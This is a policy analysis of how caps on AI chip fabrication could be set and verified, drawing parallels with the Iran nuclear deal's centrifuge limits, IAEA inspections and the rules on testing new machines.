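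A cap on wafer starts works only if it specifies the node. An analyst quoted in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (Lapedus, 2026) says TSMC is converting some of its 28-nanometre capacity in Taiwan to 3 nanometres. Under a cap on total wafer starts, a country could convert its older fabs in the same way and make far more AI chips without exceeding its limit.

Published data are too poor to support a cap by node. The OECD compared two commercial databases with companies' own disclosures. Samsung's website listed eleven processes for the chips it makes for other companies, from 3 to 180 nanometres. One database listed five and the other eight, and only the 3- and 28-nanometre processes appeared in both. The first database usually assigns a single node to each fab, often the most advanced it can run, so it tends to overstate advanced capacity. In China, advanced capacity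 is probably understated, because companies there have little incentive to disclose what they can make.

These gaps matter when the limit is small. The ceiling of 1,140 wafers a month is less than 0.2% of the OECD's figure for Taiwan's capacity for processors below 20 nanometres. Outside estimates could never show whether a country was above or below it. An agreement would have to rely on the fabs' own production records, which inspectors would need to verify.

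Wafer starts measure the amount of silicon processed rather than the computing power produced. If a fab raised its yield from 60% to 80%, it would get a third more working chips from the same number of wafers. A better design would increase the computing power of each chip. Since a wafer of phone processors counts the same as a wafer of AI processors, a limit low enough to constrain AI chip production would also shut down most production of advanced phone and computer chips.

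### The American guardrails

US law already contains a limit on fab capacity. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered companies subsidies to make chips in the United States if they accepted "guardrails" that restricted their expansion in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea for ten years after the award. The Commerce Department defined the terms in September 2023 in its rule *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding*.

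The rule measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts a year and a packaging plant's capacity in packages a year. A company that took the money could not build a new advanced fab in those countries or expand an existing one by more than 5%. The limits were looser for older chips (for processors, 28 nanometres and above). A company could expand an existing fab for these chips by up to 10%, but could expand it further or build a new one only if at least 85% of the output went into products used in the host country.

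Each company's agreement with the department recorded the capacity of its existing fabs as a baseline for the percentages. The company had to notify the department of planned expansions, and the department could reclaim the entire subsidy if the company broke the rules.

A treaty could borrow these legal definitions. But the 5% limit applies only to growth from added cleanrooms, production lines or other physical space, so a company could expand by much more than 5% by fitting faster tools into an existing hall. That is reasonable for a rule meant to stop subsidised companies from building up China's industry while letting them keep their existing fabs competitive, but it would be a serious gap in a cap meant to preserve breakout time. The penalty would not work in a treaty either, because a government that broke the treaty would have no subsidy to repay.

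### Counting chips, memory and packages

Finished chips, weighted by performance, come closest to what an agreement would be meant to limit. Scher and colleagues use H100-equivalents to decide which groups of chips need monitoring. A cap in the same unit would exclude phone and computer processors and give more weight to higher-performing chips.

Designers could try to make their chips score low. If the unit counted only 8-bit operations, for example, they could shift performance to another number format useful for training. Manufacturers could also sell AI chips as graphics cards, or disable part of a chip and restore it later. Inspectors could limit these tricks by testing chips on real training work and counting what the hardware could do with every part enabled.

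The larger problem, as with any limit on output, is spare capacity. A company could stay within its limit by using most of its capacity for phone processors, then switch to AI chips when its government left the agreement.

A cap on either HBM or advanced packaging would limit a country's AI chip output even if its fabs could print many more processors, because a country can make no more AI chips than its scarcest step allows. The fabs that make other processors could therefore stay open. For H100s with 80 gigabytes of HBM each, the ceiling of 41,000 chips a month corresponds to 41,000 packages and about 3.3 million gigabytes of HBM.

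Memory makers could get around an HBM limit by converting other production. In the July call, ASML's management said HBM and ordinary DDR memory use the same underlying technology, and that manufacturers had recently shifted some production between the two because DDR prices were high. A country could therefore keep a large DDR industry and convert it after leaving an agreement. Capping all memory wafers would prevent this, but it would also make memory for phones and computers, already in short supply in 2026, more expensive.

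Packaging has fewer uses outside AI, though some other high-end processors need it too. Counting packages a year, as the American rule does, would be too crude because a manufacturer could put more processors and memory into each package. A limit on the total area of silicon packaged would be harder to avoid. A cap would again need to measure capacity and not just count tools, because packaging equipment is improving. ASML shipped its first lithography tool for advanced packaging in 2025 and says it is up to four times as productive as existing machines.

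A cap on packaging and HBM capacity, tested at full speed, would do the least harm to other industries but would probably give less warning than a cap on lithography. Fedasiuk and Torres name processor fabrication, memory and packaging as the three bottlenecks for China's AI chips, and consider fabrication the hardest to reproduce. A country that kept its EUV fabs for phone processors would already have the hardest part. Its breakout time would depend on how quickly it could convert memory lines and build new packaging plants, and governments would need a good estimate of that before setting the cap.

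## How were the centrifuge limits checked, and how could limits on a fab be checked?

A limit on centrifuges or lithography tools is only as reliable as inspectors' count of them. In Iran, the IAEA monitored centrifuge production and use, from the machines that made the parts to the gas inside finished cascades. Inspectors could also count a fab's tools, parts and products, but its owner would want to keep much of what they saw secret from competitors and foreign governments.

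### How inspectors checked Iran

While Iran was complying with the deal, inspectors spent 3,000 calendar days a year there, according to Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA. They attached some 2,000 tamper-proof seals and collected hundreds of thousands of camera images a day. World Nuclear News' *IAEA confirms Iranian cooperation* reported that they had visited more than 190 buildings. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) put the cost of the extra inspections at €9.2 million a year, which is less than a tenth of the price of one EUV tool. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that most of the deal's monitoring used standard methods, applied more often or at more kinds of site.

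Many of the seals and cameras guarded items that were supposed to stay in place, such as the centrifuges Iran had put into storage. A broken seal would show that someone had opened a storage area, and the camera images would help inspectors work out what had left it. Some seals were electronic and sent their status to inspectors elsewhere on the site. The agency's resulting records were precise enough to show that Iran took 97 IR-1s out of storage to replace failed ones in the three months to February 2021.

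An online monitor at the main Natanz plant measured the enrichment level of the gas in the pipes. Inspectors could follow the work remotely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022), and would have seen enrichment above 3.67% without waiting for laboratory results. Sources differ on where the readings were sent. FDD (2022), a Washington think tank, describes a device that sent them to Vienna within hours, while the annex that the EEAS published provides for sending them to IAEA offices at each site. Either way, this kind of monitor could detect enrichment only at plants where it had been installed.

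Inspectors could also enter any part of the Natanz enrichment plants daily on request, and had similar rights at Fordow. These visits let them see changes to the pipework as well as to the gas. On 4 January 2021, they confirmed that Iran had connected the six cascades at Fordow into three pairs and had begun feeding them reactor-grade uranium to enrich it to 20%.

The agency counted centrifuge parts to guard against a secret plant. Every centrifuge needs a rotor tube, and some designs join several tubes with flexible metal sleeves called bellows. Iran had to declare all its tubes and bellows, including those inside finished centrifuges, and inspectors numbered and counted them. The agency also used cameras to monitor the machines that shaped tubes from metal or wound them from carbon fibre. A secret plant would therefore have needed rotors from outside this system.

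The system had a gap further up the supply chain. By February 2021 Iran was making rotor tubes from carbon fibre that the agency did not keep under surveillance. The gap mattered little while cameras covered the workshops, because inspectors could still count the tubes. Without the cameras, they would not know how much fibre Iran had or how many tubes it could make.

The deal's 24-day procedure covered sites that Iran had not declared. If the IAEA suspected secret nuclear work at one, it first had to ask Iran for an explanation, with no deadline. Once the agency requested access, the two sides had 14 days to agree on a visit or another way to settle the matter. If they failed, the Joint Commission had up to seven days to advise on what Iran should do, and Iran then had three days to do it. Five of the Commission's eight members could decide, so the United States, the three European governments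 and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

Whether 24 days was too long depended on what Iran might be hiding. Enrichment scatters distinctive uranium particles, as Baker notes, and these are hard to clean up completely. A workshop that made rotor tubes but never handled uranium would leave no such particles, so Iran might have had time to empty it.

### What the IAEA lost in 2021 and 2022

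In a letter of 15 February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would stop eight sets of monitoring measures on 23 February. The agency negotiated a stopgap under which its cameras and enrichment monitor would keep recording, but the data would stay in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, inspectors could use the recordings to reconstruct what they had missed. They call such an unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

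The record soon had a gap. In June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). Iran did not let the agency install replacement cameras until December, and the agency could not be sure that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime. By contrast, when Iran wanted to use rotor-making machines at Natanz in April 2022, inspectors installed cameras before taking the seals off the machines, according to the IAEA (2022).

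In June 2022 Iran had the agency's 27 extra cameras removed, along with the enrichment monitor. About 40 other cameras stayed, according to *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal* (Gambrell, 2022). Iran's basic safeguards agreement still applied, so inspectors could measure uranium at declared plants, but they could no longer track centrifuge production. Rafael Grossi warned that Iran could now make new centrifuges and divert them to unknown locations, according to The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*.

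Grossi thought the record could survive an interruption of three or four weeks at most. By September he had told the agency's board that confirming Iran's declared inventory of centrifuges would involve "considerable challenges" even if Iran cooperated fully again, The Jewish Press (2022) reported. Inspectors who miss six months of enrichment can later weigh the uranium a country shows them, but they have no similar way to count centrifuges it made during the gap and hid.

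A monitoring gap at a fab would do the same kind of damage. If the gap lasted as long as the one at Karaj, a fab working at the earlier section's ceiling of 41,000 H100-equivalents a month would make about 250,000, most of the 290,000 needed for the example training run.

### Six checks for a fab

No known proposal contains a complete scheme for inspecting a capped fab. The table combines published ideas with parallels from the Iran deal, and its ratings are judgements.

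| Check | Nearest equivalent in Iran | Reliability | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of lithography tools | Count of installed centrifuges | High at declared fabs | Low for most owners |
| Accounting for optics and light sources | Count of rotor tubes and bellows | Medium | Medium, mainly for suppliers |
| Tool logs | Online enrichment monitor | High only if inspectors control the device | High for full logs, low for a wafer counter |
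| Wafer and mask counts | Measurement of uranium entering and leaving a plant | Medium | High |
| Power and chemical use | Monitoring of uranium ore | High for a shutdown, low for output | Low |
| Tracking through packaging | Seals and cameras on stored items | High for declared chips | Low to medium |

To keep the register, inspectors would record each tool's serial number and position and check both at every visit. ASML's sales records would give them an independent list of EUV tools. But a serial number alone is weak evidence. In testimony to Congress, Allen cited an investigation that found smugglers had copied the serial numbers of AI servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. Inspectors would do better to attach their own seals.

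Inspectors would also need a verified plan of the building. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes two SMIC fabs in China that are legally separate but work as one, because an automated overhead track carries wafers between them. Inspectors who counted tools in only one building would miss any work done in the other. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants during construction to rule out hidden rooms and pipes, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests doing the same for data centres. The method would suit fabs at least as well.

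A register would not reveal a machine assembled secretly from parts. Numbering the mirrors and light sources of EUV tools would help close this gap, as counting rotor tubes did in Iran. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate tracking parts and raw materials as moderately feasible, with one to three years of preparation. They are unsure whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking. Worn parts would need attention too, because someone might be able to repair a discarded mirror and use it as a spare. Oversight of this kind is weak today. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that gaps in servicing rules and in checks after sale let Chinese fabs maintain restricted tools.

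Tool logs could show how many wafers a machine had exposed, but the owner could edit them. Baker instead suggests fitting instruments to chipmaking machines or their power systems. This is closer to the IAEA's enrichment monitor because inspectors would control the device. A full log could also contain information valuable to a competitor, such as how many layers a process used, the light dose for each and how often the machine stopped. A device that only counted wafers would reveal little about how the fab worked.

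Counting wafers would be enough to police a cap on wafer starts. If the cap applied to AI chips, inspectors would also have to know what the fab had printed on the wafers. Once someone had identified each design by examining its masks or a finished wafer, a record of which masks were in use would show when the fab switched from phone processors to AI processors. Die size would be a rough guide, because phone processors are much smaller than H100s, but a designer could defeat this test by dividing an AI processor into several small dies.

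A fab could also cheat by reporting working processors as rejects. Inspectors could not rule out a high reject rate, because Fedasiuk and Torres estimate low yields for China's 5-nanometre process. Suppose a fab starts 1,140 wafers a month, the earlier ceiling, and reports a yield of 50% when the true yield is 60%. It could hide nearly 7,000 processors a month, or about 82,000 a year. To prevent this, inspectors would have to test rejected dies or watch the fab destroy them.

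Records of power and chemical use would be the least intrusive evidence. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that electricity data and satellite images could confirm that a fab had shut down. Inspectors could learn little from them about what a running fab was making, because phone and AI processors go through much the same steps. Chemical purchases might reveal a large undeclared production line but probably not an extra few per cent of output.

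The last check would follow processors from the fab through packaging to a data centre. Baker would monitor the fab's exits continuously, as nuclear arms treaties have done at some factories. Once the chips were in place, inspectors could rely on random samples. His formula, for a single round of inspection, is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Here N is the number of chips on the register, M the number that have gone missing, p the desired chance of finding at least one missing chip, and n the number to check. Suppose the register lists 31 million chips and a country has secretly removed 290,000. Inspectors would need to check about 245 randomly chosen chips for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If 10,000 were missing, they would need to check about 7,100 for the same chance.

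Checking these small samples may take little effort, but it can only reveal chips that are missing from their registered locations. It can't detect chips that were never registered, so tracking depends on an accurate count at the fab.

### How much confidence could these checks give?

Baker concludes that methods from nuclear arms control could reliably account for AI chips. He considers three ways to produce chips secretly: under-reporting a fab's output, adding undeclared machines to a known fab, and building a secret fab. At least two kinds of check would work against each, and other checks could find the chips after they were made. He counts at least five layers of defence against a serious attempt to hold many chips at undeclared sites, and thinks some could have a 90% chance of detecting it. He offers the scheme as evidence that verification is possible, not as a policy recommendation.

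Scher and Thiergart are also optimistic about checking known fabs. They rate inspection and continuous monitoring, including cameras, inventory audits and staff interviews, as highly feasible within a year. They assume that governments strongly support the agreement, but also that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on evasion.

Adding layers helps most when they fail independently. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of violations would together miss 1%. But in Iran, one letter announced the end of eight sets of measures on a single day. Baker's layers therefore protect much better against a government that cheats in secret than against one that expels the inspectors. The expulsion would be a warning, but it would not show other governments what the fabs were making.

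Inspections could also be expensive if they stopped production. Baker estimates that interruptions from inspecting AI chips would cost about 0.006% of world output even if AI chips made up the entire world economy, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections. But he assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without stopping production, and says that costs could otherwise be much higher. Nuclear plants tend to shut down for their yearly inventory, but that would be much harder for a fab, because its wafers spend months moving through the process.

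### Could a country build a secret fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that fabs for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build secretly today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. But as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for dangerous systems, a smaller and simpler fab might be enough. Even then, they argue, inspectors would have more trouble finding hidden data centres, which would be smaller than the fabs.

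Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion. They note that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, and they think tracking critical equipment such as EUV tools could probably prevent secret production for years. But they worry that highly capable AI could help a country find another way to make chips.

A secret fab may be easier to hide than these arguments about size suggest. By the previous section's estimate, fewer than ten immersion tools could print all the AI processor dies that Huawei wants in 2026. A secret fab would therefore need few lithography tools, but it would still need equipment for every other step, a steady supply of chemicals, memory for the finished chips, and engineers, who are scarce. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts can contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication.

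A secret fab's purchases and staff might expose it sooner than its appearance would. Scher and Thiergart think satellites can already help detect fab construction, but a finished fab could look like another kind of factory. Its electricity use wouldn't be conclusive either, because smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also draw power continuously, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

Nuclear inspectors have usually needed outside help to find secret sites. Baker identifies four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. The IAEA's ordinary procedures started none of these investigations. This suggests a chip agreement would need a way to receive tips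 from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and a right to visit the sites they name.

A 24-day wait for such a visit would probably be acceptable at a suspected fab, because its owner could hardly dismantle it and remove every trace in that time. The same wait would be far too long for a store of chips, because trucks could empty the building overnight and chips leave nothing comparable to uranium particles.

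Even detecting every new fab would not account for chips that have already been made. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips could be traced to the companies that owned them. They expect that further work could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million untraced.

### Trade secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman give a general reason to doubt that countries would accept such inspections. They argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a country is complying, but not so much that it threatens that country's security. If no level of inspection does both, the two sides won't reach an agreement, even when limits would make both better off.

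Iran's experience fits this argument. Israel began bombing Iran in 2025, the day after Iran declared the plant at Isfahan. The timing doesn't show that inspectors leaked anything, but other governments will have noticed.

The locations of large commercial fabs are already public, so an attacker would learn little from inspections about where to strike. Their owners would worry more about leaks of manufacturing secrets, such as process settings, yields and customers' chip designs. A rival could use this information to catch up, and its government might see that as a military gain as well as a commercial one.

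A common reply is managed access, which lets a site's owner hide sensitive things as long as inspectors can still confirm what they came to check. For example, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the owner may cover equipment, log off computers or let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Similarly, the Iran deal let Iran propose alternatives to a visit at an undeclared site, and the parties asked the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. For chip designs, Scher and Thiergart suggest a small group of experts from each country, working under strict information security.

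Managed access should work well for a tool register, a wafer counter and monitoring at the exits, because none of these requires inspectors to know how a process works. The enrichment monitor is a good precedent, since it measured the gas in a pipe without revealing how Iran built its centrifuges. Yields and masks are harder to check because the information inspectors need is itself secret. A trusted device might compare a fab's true yield with its declared one and report only whether they matched, but no known source describes one. Baker thinks it is unclear whether AI inspections could protect valuable research as well as nuclear inspections have. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze commercial and sovereignty objections, but accept that these might stop an inspection scheme before any technical problem did.

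The serial numbers in the tool register would show the United States which restricted machines Chinese fabs were using and might help it trace who had sold or serviced them. American officials could then use this information to tighten export controls. China would therefore have good reason to refuse even a register unless the agreement also limited how other governments could use it.

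## Can development of the next chip process be limited as centrifuge testing was?

The Iran deal allowed Iran to test better centrifuges, but only a few at a time and without keeping the enriched uranium. These rules delayed the construction of large plants using advanced centrifuges, but they did not stop Iran from learning how to build the machines. Similar rules would be harder to apply to chips, because a pilot line for a new process uses the same tools as a full factory and can make enough processors to exceed a tight cap.

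### What Iran was allowed to test

Under the annex published by the EEAS, Iran could test four advanced models with uranium during the first ten years. It could run one IR-5, a cascade of up to ten IR-4s, and small groups of IR-6s and IR-8s that could grow to 30 machines each after eight and a half years. It could also run mechanical tests, without uranium, on up to two machines of each of seven models to see whether a design held together at speed. Tests with uranium had to take place at the pilot plant at Natanz, and mechanical tests either there or at a research centre in Tehran. Iran had to dismantle the full cascades of 164 IR-2ms and 164 IR-4s it had been running at the pilot plant and put the machines in storage.

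Testing a centrifuge with uranium also enriches the uranium, so the deal required Iran to recombine the enriched and depleted gas afterwards. In the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades, welded pipes joined the two streams so that nobody could draw off either one. The Institute for Science and International Security notes that Iran measured the enrichment before the gas mixed again, so it still got the test data.

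The tests were also too small to matter much for breakout. By the Institute's estimates of each model's output, ten IR-4s, 30 IR-6s and 30 IR-8s would together have had about a seventh of the capacity of the 5,060 IR-1s. The machines Iran was testing with uranium in May 2019 had less than 3% of the IR-1s' capacity.

Iran could design new centrifuges on computers without restriction, including at universities. To build a prototype, it first had to present the project to the Joint Commission and get its approval. The annex also closed two ways around these rules. For ten years Iran could not work on other methods of separating isotopes, such as lasers, and for 15 years it needed the Commission's approval to do enrichment research with foreign partners.

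The deal limited centrifuge testing but banned computer models of nuclear explosive devices altogether. The stricter rule makes sense because simulating a bomb has almost no civilian use, unlike improving a centrifuge.

### Disputes over the numbers

The annex allowed tests of the IR-6 in "intermediate cascades" but did not specify the number of machines. Iran's confidential plan was only a little more precise, allowing "roughly 10" IR-6s and then "roughly 20" for about equal periods. For the IR-8, it set out a year of mechanical tests, then uranium tests of one machine, then three, then roughly ten, then roughly twenty.

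*Update on Iran's Compliance with the JCPOA Nuclear Limits* (Albright, 2017) reports that Iran had run 13 to 15 IR-6 centrifuges together by August 2017. The limit was "roughly 10". Albright wrote that most people took this to mean nine to eleven, and that the American and European governments insisted on ten. Iran had also built eight IR-8s when it was allowed to test only one with uranium. Albright reported an allegation that Iran was doing extra mechanical tests and calling them "quality assurance".

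Then all but one of the IR-8s broke, along with many of the IR-6s, because their carbon-fibre bellows failed. This reduced the number of working centrifuges, and Albright called the result "accidental compliance". He warned that Iran could use the breakages to justify making many more centrifuges.

A more public dispute followed in 2019, after the IAEA reported in May that Iran had installed up to 33 IR-6s, had tested no more than ten of them with uranium, and had kept no enriched uranium from its research. The United States called this a clear violation, while European diplomats called it a "gray area", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses Iran Prematurely of Violating Nuclear Deal*. Neither the annex nor the leaked plan seemed to specify when Iran could install machines it was not yet testing. The Joint Commission took up the question, but Iran dropped its research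 limits that autumn.

The additional IR-6s could not have shortened breakout time by much, though they gave Iran a head start on the next stage of testing. A chip agreement would face the same question of whether installed machines count toward the limit when a company says it is not using them yet. Counting every installed tool would be safer.

### What Iran did with the knowledge

Iran expanded its tests quickly once it dropped the limits. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) reports that the IR-6 cascade grew to 72 machines in early 2020 and 135 by June. In April 2021 Iran began using IR-4s and IR-6s to make uranium enriched to 60%, less than two years after inspectors counted ten IR-6s being tested. By mid-November 2021 it had installed 2,101 advanced centrifuges, which together could enrich about 48% more than its 6,290 IR-1s, according to the Institute for Science and International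 Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021).

Some of this speed came from work Iran had done before the deal. By August 2013, it had installed six large cascades of IR-2ms at the main Natanz plant, and the deal let it store those machines instead of destroying them. When Iran began enriching with advanced centrifuges at that plant in late 2020, it started with the IR-2m. The Institute describes this as rebuilding, whereas Iran's expansion of the IR-4 and IR-6 went beyond anything it had done before.

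The more troubling evidence is that from November 2019 Iran installed seven types of centrifuge beyond the seven that the deal permitted. The Institute infers that development had continued during the deal and had accelerated in secret by the time the United States withdrew. That is plausible, since Iran could hardly have developed seven machines from scratch in a few months. But the speed of installation does not show how much of the work broke the rules, because Iran had been free to design on computers all along and not every model was new. Iran had first tested the IR-3 eleven years before bringing it back in 2019.

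By May 2025, just before the Israeli and American strikes, Iran had installed about 7,060 IR-2ms, 4,321 IR-4s and 3,256 IR-6s. It had only one IR-8 and one IR-9, and neither was producing enriched uranium, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025). Before the deal, Iran had run cascades of all three models it later installed in the thousands, but not of the IR-8. More than eight years after first feeding uranium into an IR-8, Iran still had no production cascade of them, although no rule had prevented one since 2019.

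This suggests that the step from a single machine to a cascade is the one worth controlling. The Institute also calls that step critical and complains that the deal allowed it for the IR-6 and IR-8 from the first year.

### Can a country lose what it has learned?

Levite wrote in 2021 that Iran's new knowledge and experience "cannot be erased". Rafael Grossi likewise said, "once you know how to do stuff, you know". The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that only a complete stop, or at least a moratorium, could truly limit centrifuge research.

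They are right about the knowledge, but Iran also needed machines, materials and factories to use it. The Institute itself estimated that if Iran returned to the deal's limits but kept its advanced centrifuges in storage, its breakout time would be only five or six months. It suggested destroying the machines as one way to keep that time near twelve months, although Iran's engineers would know just as much either way. Levite proposed the milder step of having a third country hold the centrifuges, their components and the equipment for making them until 2031.

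Materials and factories held Iran back too. It had trouble buying maraging steel, a very strong alloy used for bellows, so it turned to carbon fibre, which is stiffer and more likely to crack. Sabotage at two of its centrifuge plants then slowed production. An Iranian law of December 2020 called for 1,000 IR-6s by late 2021, but Iran had installed only about 545 by late May 2022, according to *Video Walk-Through of Iran’s New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022).

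The same distinction applies to chipmaking. A company that had developed a new process would keep the recipe whatever an agreement required, but it could not use the recipe without a fab equipped with suitable tools.

### How chipmakers develop a new node

A new chip process begins with research on transistor shapes and materials, often at universities or shared centres such as imec in Belgium. This research can take a decade or more. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built early versions of the FinFET, a transistor with a raised fin, in the late 1990s. Intel put it into volume production in 2011.

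Engineers then combine the new steps into a complete process and try it on test wafers. These usually carry large blocks of memory cells, whose regular layout makes defects easy to find. Some wafers go through only a few steps, and engineers get results within days or weeks. A full run at normal speed takes 14 to 20 weeks, so only five to seven consecutive runs fit into two years. Companies therefore rush their test wafers through the fab and run many experiments in parallel.

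Engineers use a pilot line, a small but complete set of production tools, to test whether the process works repeatedly. The Japanese company Rapidus began making test transistors on its 2-nanometre pilot line in 2025 and planned volume production for 2027. In trial production, which the industry calls risk production, the fab makes customers' designs before it has fully proven the process. TSMC began this stage for its 3-nanometre process in 2021 and started volume production at the end of 2022.

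No known proposal sets a limit for each of these stages. The limits in the table are adapted from the centrifuge rules. The times and volumes are rough estimates, because companies seldom publish them and the stages overlap.

| Stage | Usual time | Wafers a month | Matching limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 5 to 10 years or more | Tens | Free modelling; approval before building a new type of transistor | Laboratories are small, and researchers publish their results |
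| Test wafers | 2 to 3 years | Hundreds | Destruction after measurement | Engineers keep the data |
| Pilot line | 1 to 2 years | Hundreds to a few thousand | Ceiling on tools | One EUV tool can exceed a tight cap |
| Trial production | About a year | Thousands | Approval before making customers' chips | A fab can improve an approved process in small steps |

### Where the limits would fail

Destroying test wafers would have the same effect as remixing uranium. A company couldn't build up a stock of usable chips, but it would still learn from the tests. The rule would also be easier to avoid. Iran tested centrifuges in a separate plant, whereas a chipmaker can try a new step on a few wafers in an ordinary production run, so inspectors would have to know which wafers were experiments.

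Limiting the number of tools on a pilot line would fail for a different reason. Thirty IR-6s were a small fraction of Iran's capacity, but a pilot line for an EUV process needs at least one EUV tool. By the earlier estimate, one such tool can handle about 7,600 wafers a month, far more than the production ceiling of 1,140 that gave a year's warning. Limiting the line to 100 wafers a month, or four standard boxes of 25, would work better in theory. At the yield assumed earlier, those wafers would hold about 3,600 H100-sized processors, 9% of the ceiling. Development would become much slower, but the tool could still run at full speed as soon as inspectors left.

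Requiring approval before trial production would be the easiest rule to check, because the chips made for customers at that stage leave the factory. It would be harder to decide what counts as a new process, since a company could reach the next node through many changes that each looked minor. An agreement could address this by comparing every version with a fixed reference process instead of the previous version. Inspectors could use an electron microscope to measure the spacing of transistors and wires on a finished wafer, whatever the company called the process.

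None of these limits would cover improvements in yield, which engineers achieve largely by running production and studying the faults. A Chinese fab that raised its 5-nanometre yield from 20% to 60% would triple its output of working processors without a new node or new tools.

A freeze on new nodes might not gain much time for the leading manufacturers' current technology. TSMC advertises that its 2-nanometre process fits at least 15% more transistors in the same area than its 3-nanometre process, or uses 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. By contrast, an IR-6 centrifuge does about seven times the work of an IR-1. A freeze would matter far more for a country that was several nodes behind and catching up.

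### MIRI's Article VIII

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on chips more broadly than the Iran deal restricted research on centrifuges. Article VIII covers advances in the fabrication of "AI-relevant chips or chip components" and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, as well as research on AI algorithms. A Research Controls division would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and report it to the division. They would have to prevent prohibited research, and could not fund, teach or publish it, or help another country do it. The draft does not settle which class chip research would fall into.

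Scher and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is that monitoring AI chips is feasible largely because making them is so complex and concentrated, and a simpler method could let someone make untracked chips. The second is that more efficient chips would use less electricity for the same work, so a secret data centre would be harder to find. Similar worries applied to centrifuges. Voûte and Lincy estimate that IR-2ms could do the same enrichment as IR-1s in about a fifth of the space, which would make a secret plant easier to hide.

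The Iran deal listed the machines that Iran could test and prohibited the rest. Article VIII describes the kinds of progress it would restrict and leaves the division to decide what falls within them. This suits a field where nobody can list the next inventions, but it risks disputes like the one between Iran and the United States over "intermediate cascades", on a much larger scale. It would also affect products well beyond AI. Phone and AI processors are made on the same process nodes, so a ban on better fabrication for AI chips would largely stop progress in phone chips too.

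The draft suggests checking compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main AI hardware companies employ around a million people, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial. They think monitoring companies would be cheaper than monitoring individuals, because a small group would struggle to build a fab without the industry's many specialised suppliers. This is persuasive for a private group, but a government that wanted its own chip industry could bring the suppliers together itself.

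### China's EUV programme

The Dutch government has blocked exports of EUV tools to China since 2019, and China is trying to build its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not made working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. That report is now a year old, and the secret programme may have advanced since.

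Besides generating the light, an EUV tool has to guide it with extremely precise mirrors, align each layer with the last and run reliably for months. ASML shipped its first demonstration tools in 2006 and its first EUV production system in 2013, and chipmakers needed several more years to bring EUV into volume production. China could move faster because it knows the method works and can study ASML's solutions.

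Rules modelled on the centrifuge tests might let China keep one prototype at a declared site and print wafers on it, provided inspectors saw the wafers destroyed. A second machine would need approval. A single slow prototype would be less dangerous than a commercial tool. At a tenth of the speed of ASML's standard model and a 20% yield, it could print about 9,000 H100-sized processors a month, less than a quarter of the earlier ceiling. But China would learn from it how to build a production model. If China then left the agreement, it would still need to make many copies, along with their mirrors and light sources. Monitoring the workshops that made these parts would give inspectors more warning than watching the prototype alone.

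It is unclear whether Article VIII would prohibit the programme, because a Chinese copy of a tool that ASML already sells would greatly advance China's technology but not the world's. The article's aim of preventing untracked production suggests that the prohibition should apply. If so, China could not develop its own EUV tools under the draft, and it could import them only if the United States agreed. The nuclear deal, by contrast, let Iran keep testing the machines it hoped to use later.

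Stopping the EUV programme would not stop China's process development either. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute report that SMIC sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV tools and is developing a 5-nanometre process with older immersion machines. They say this process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent. SMIC has also tested a Chinese-made immersion tool. Without access to the best equipment, its engineers turned to a worse and more expensive method but continued to make progress, as Iran's did when they switched from steel to carbon fibre.

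An agreement would therefore need to cover every method that could produce the same result, as the deal did when it barred Iran from laser enrichment. For chips, those methods would include repeated exposure with immersion tools and nanoimprint, which stamps a pattern onto the wafer. The parties would need to add other methods regularly as engineers found them.

### Does AI make free modelling unsafe?

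The deal did not need to restrict computer modelling of centrifuges because modelling was a poor substitute for testing. The Institute found that Iran's centrifuges, where data existed, produced significantly less in practice than theory predicted. The IR-8 could in theory produce about 16 SWU a year, but its bellows broke. As long as Iran had to build a machine to find such faults, the Joint Commission could control progress by controlling prototypes.

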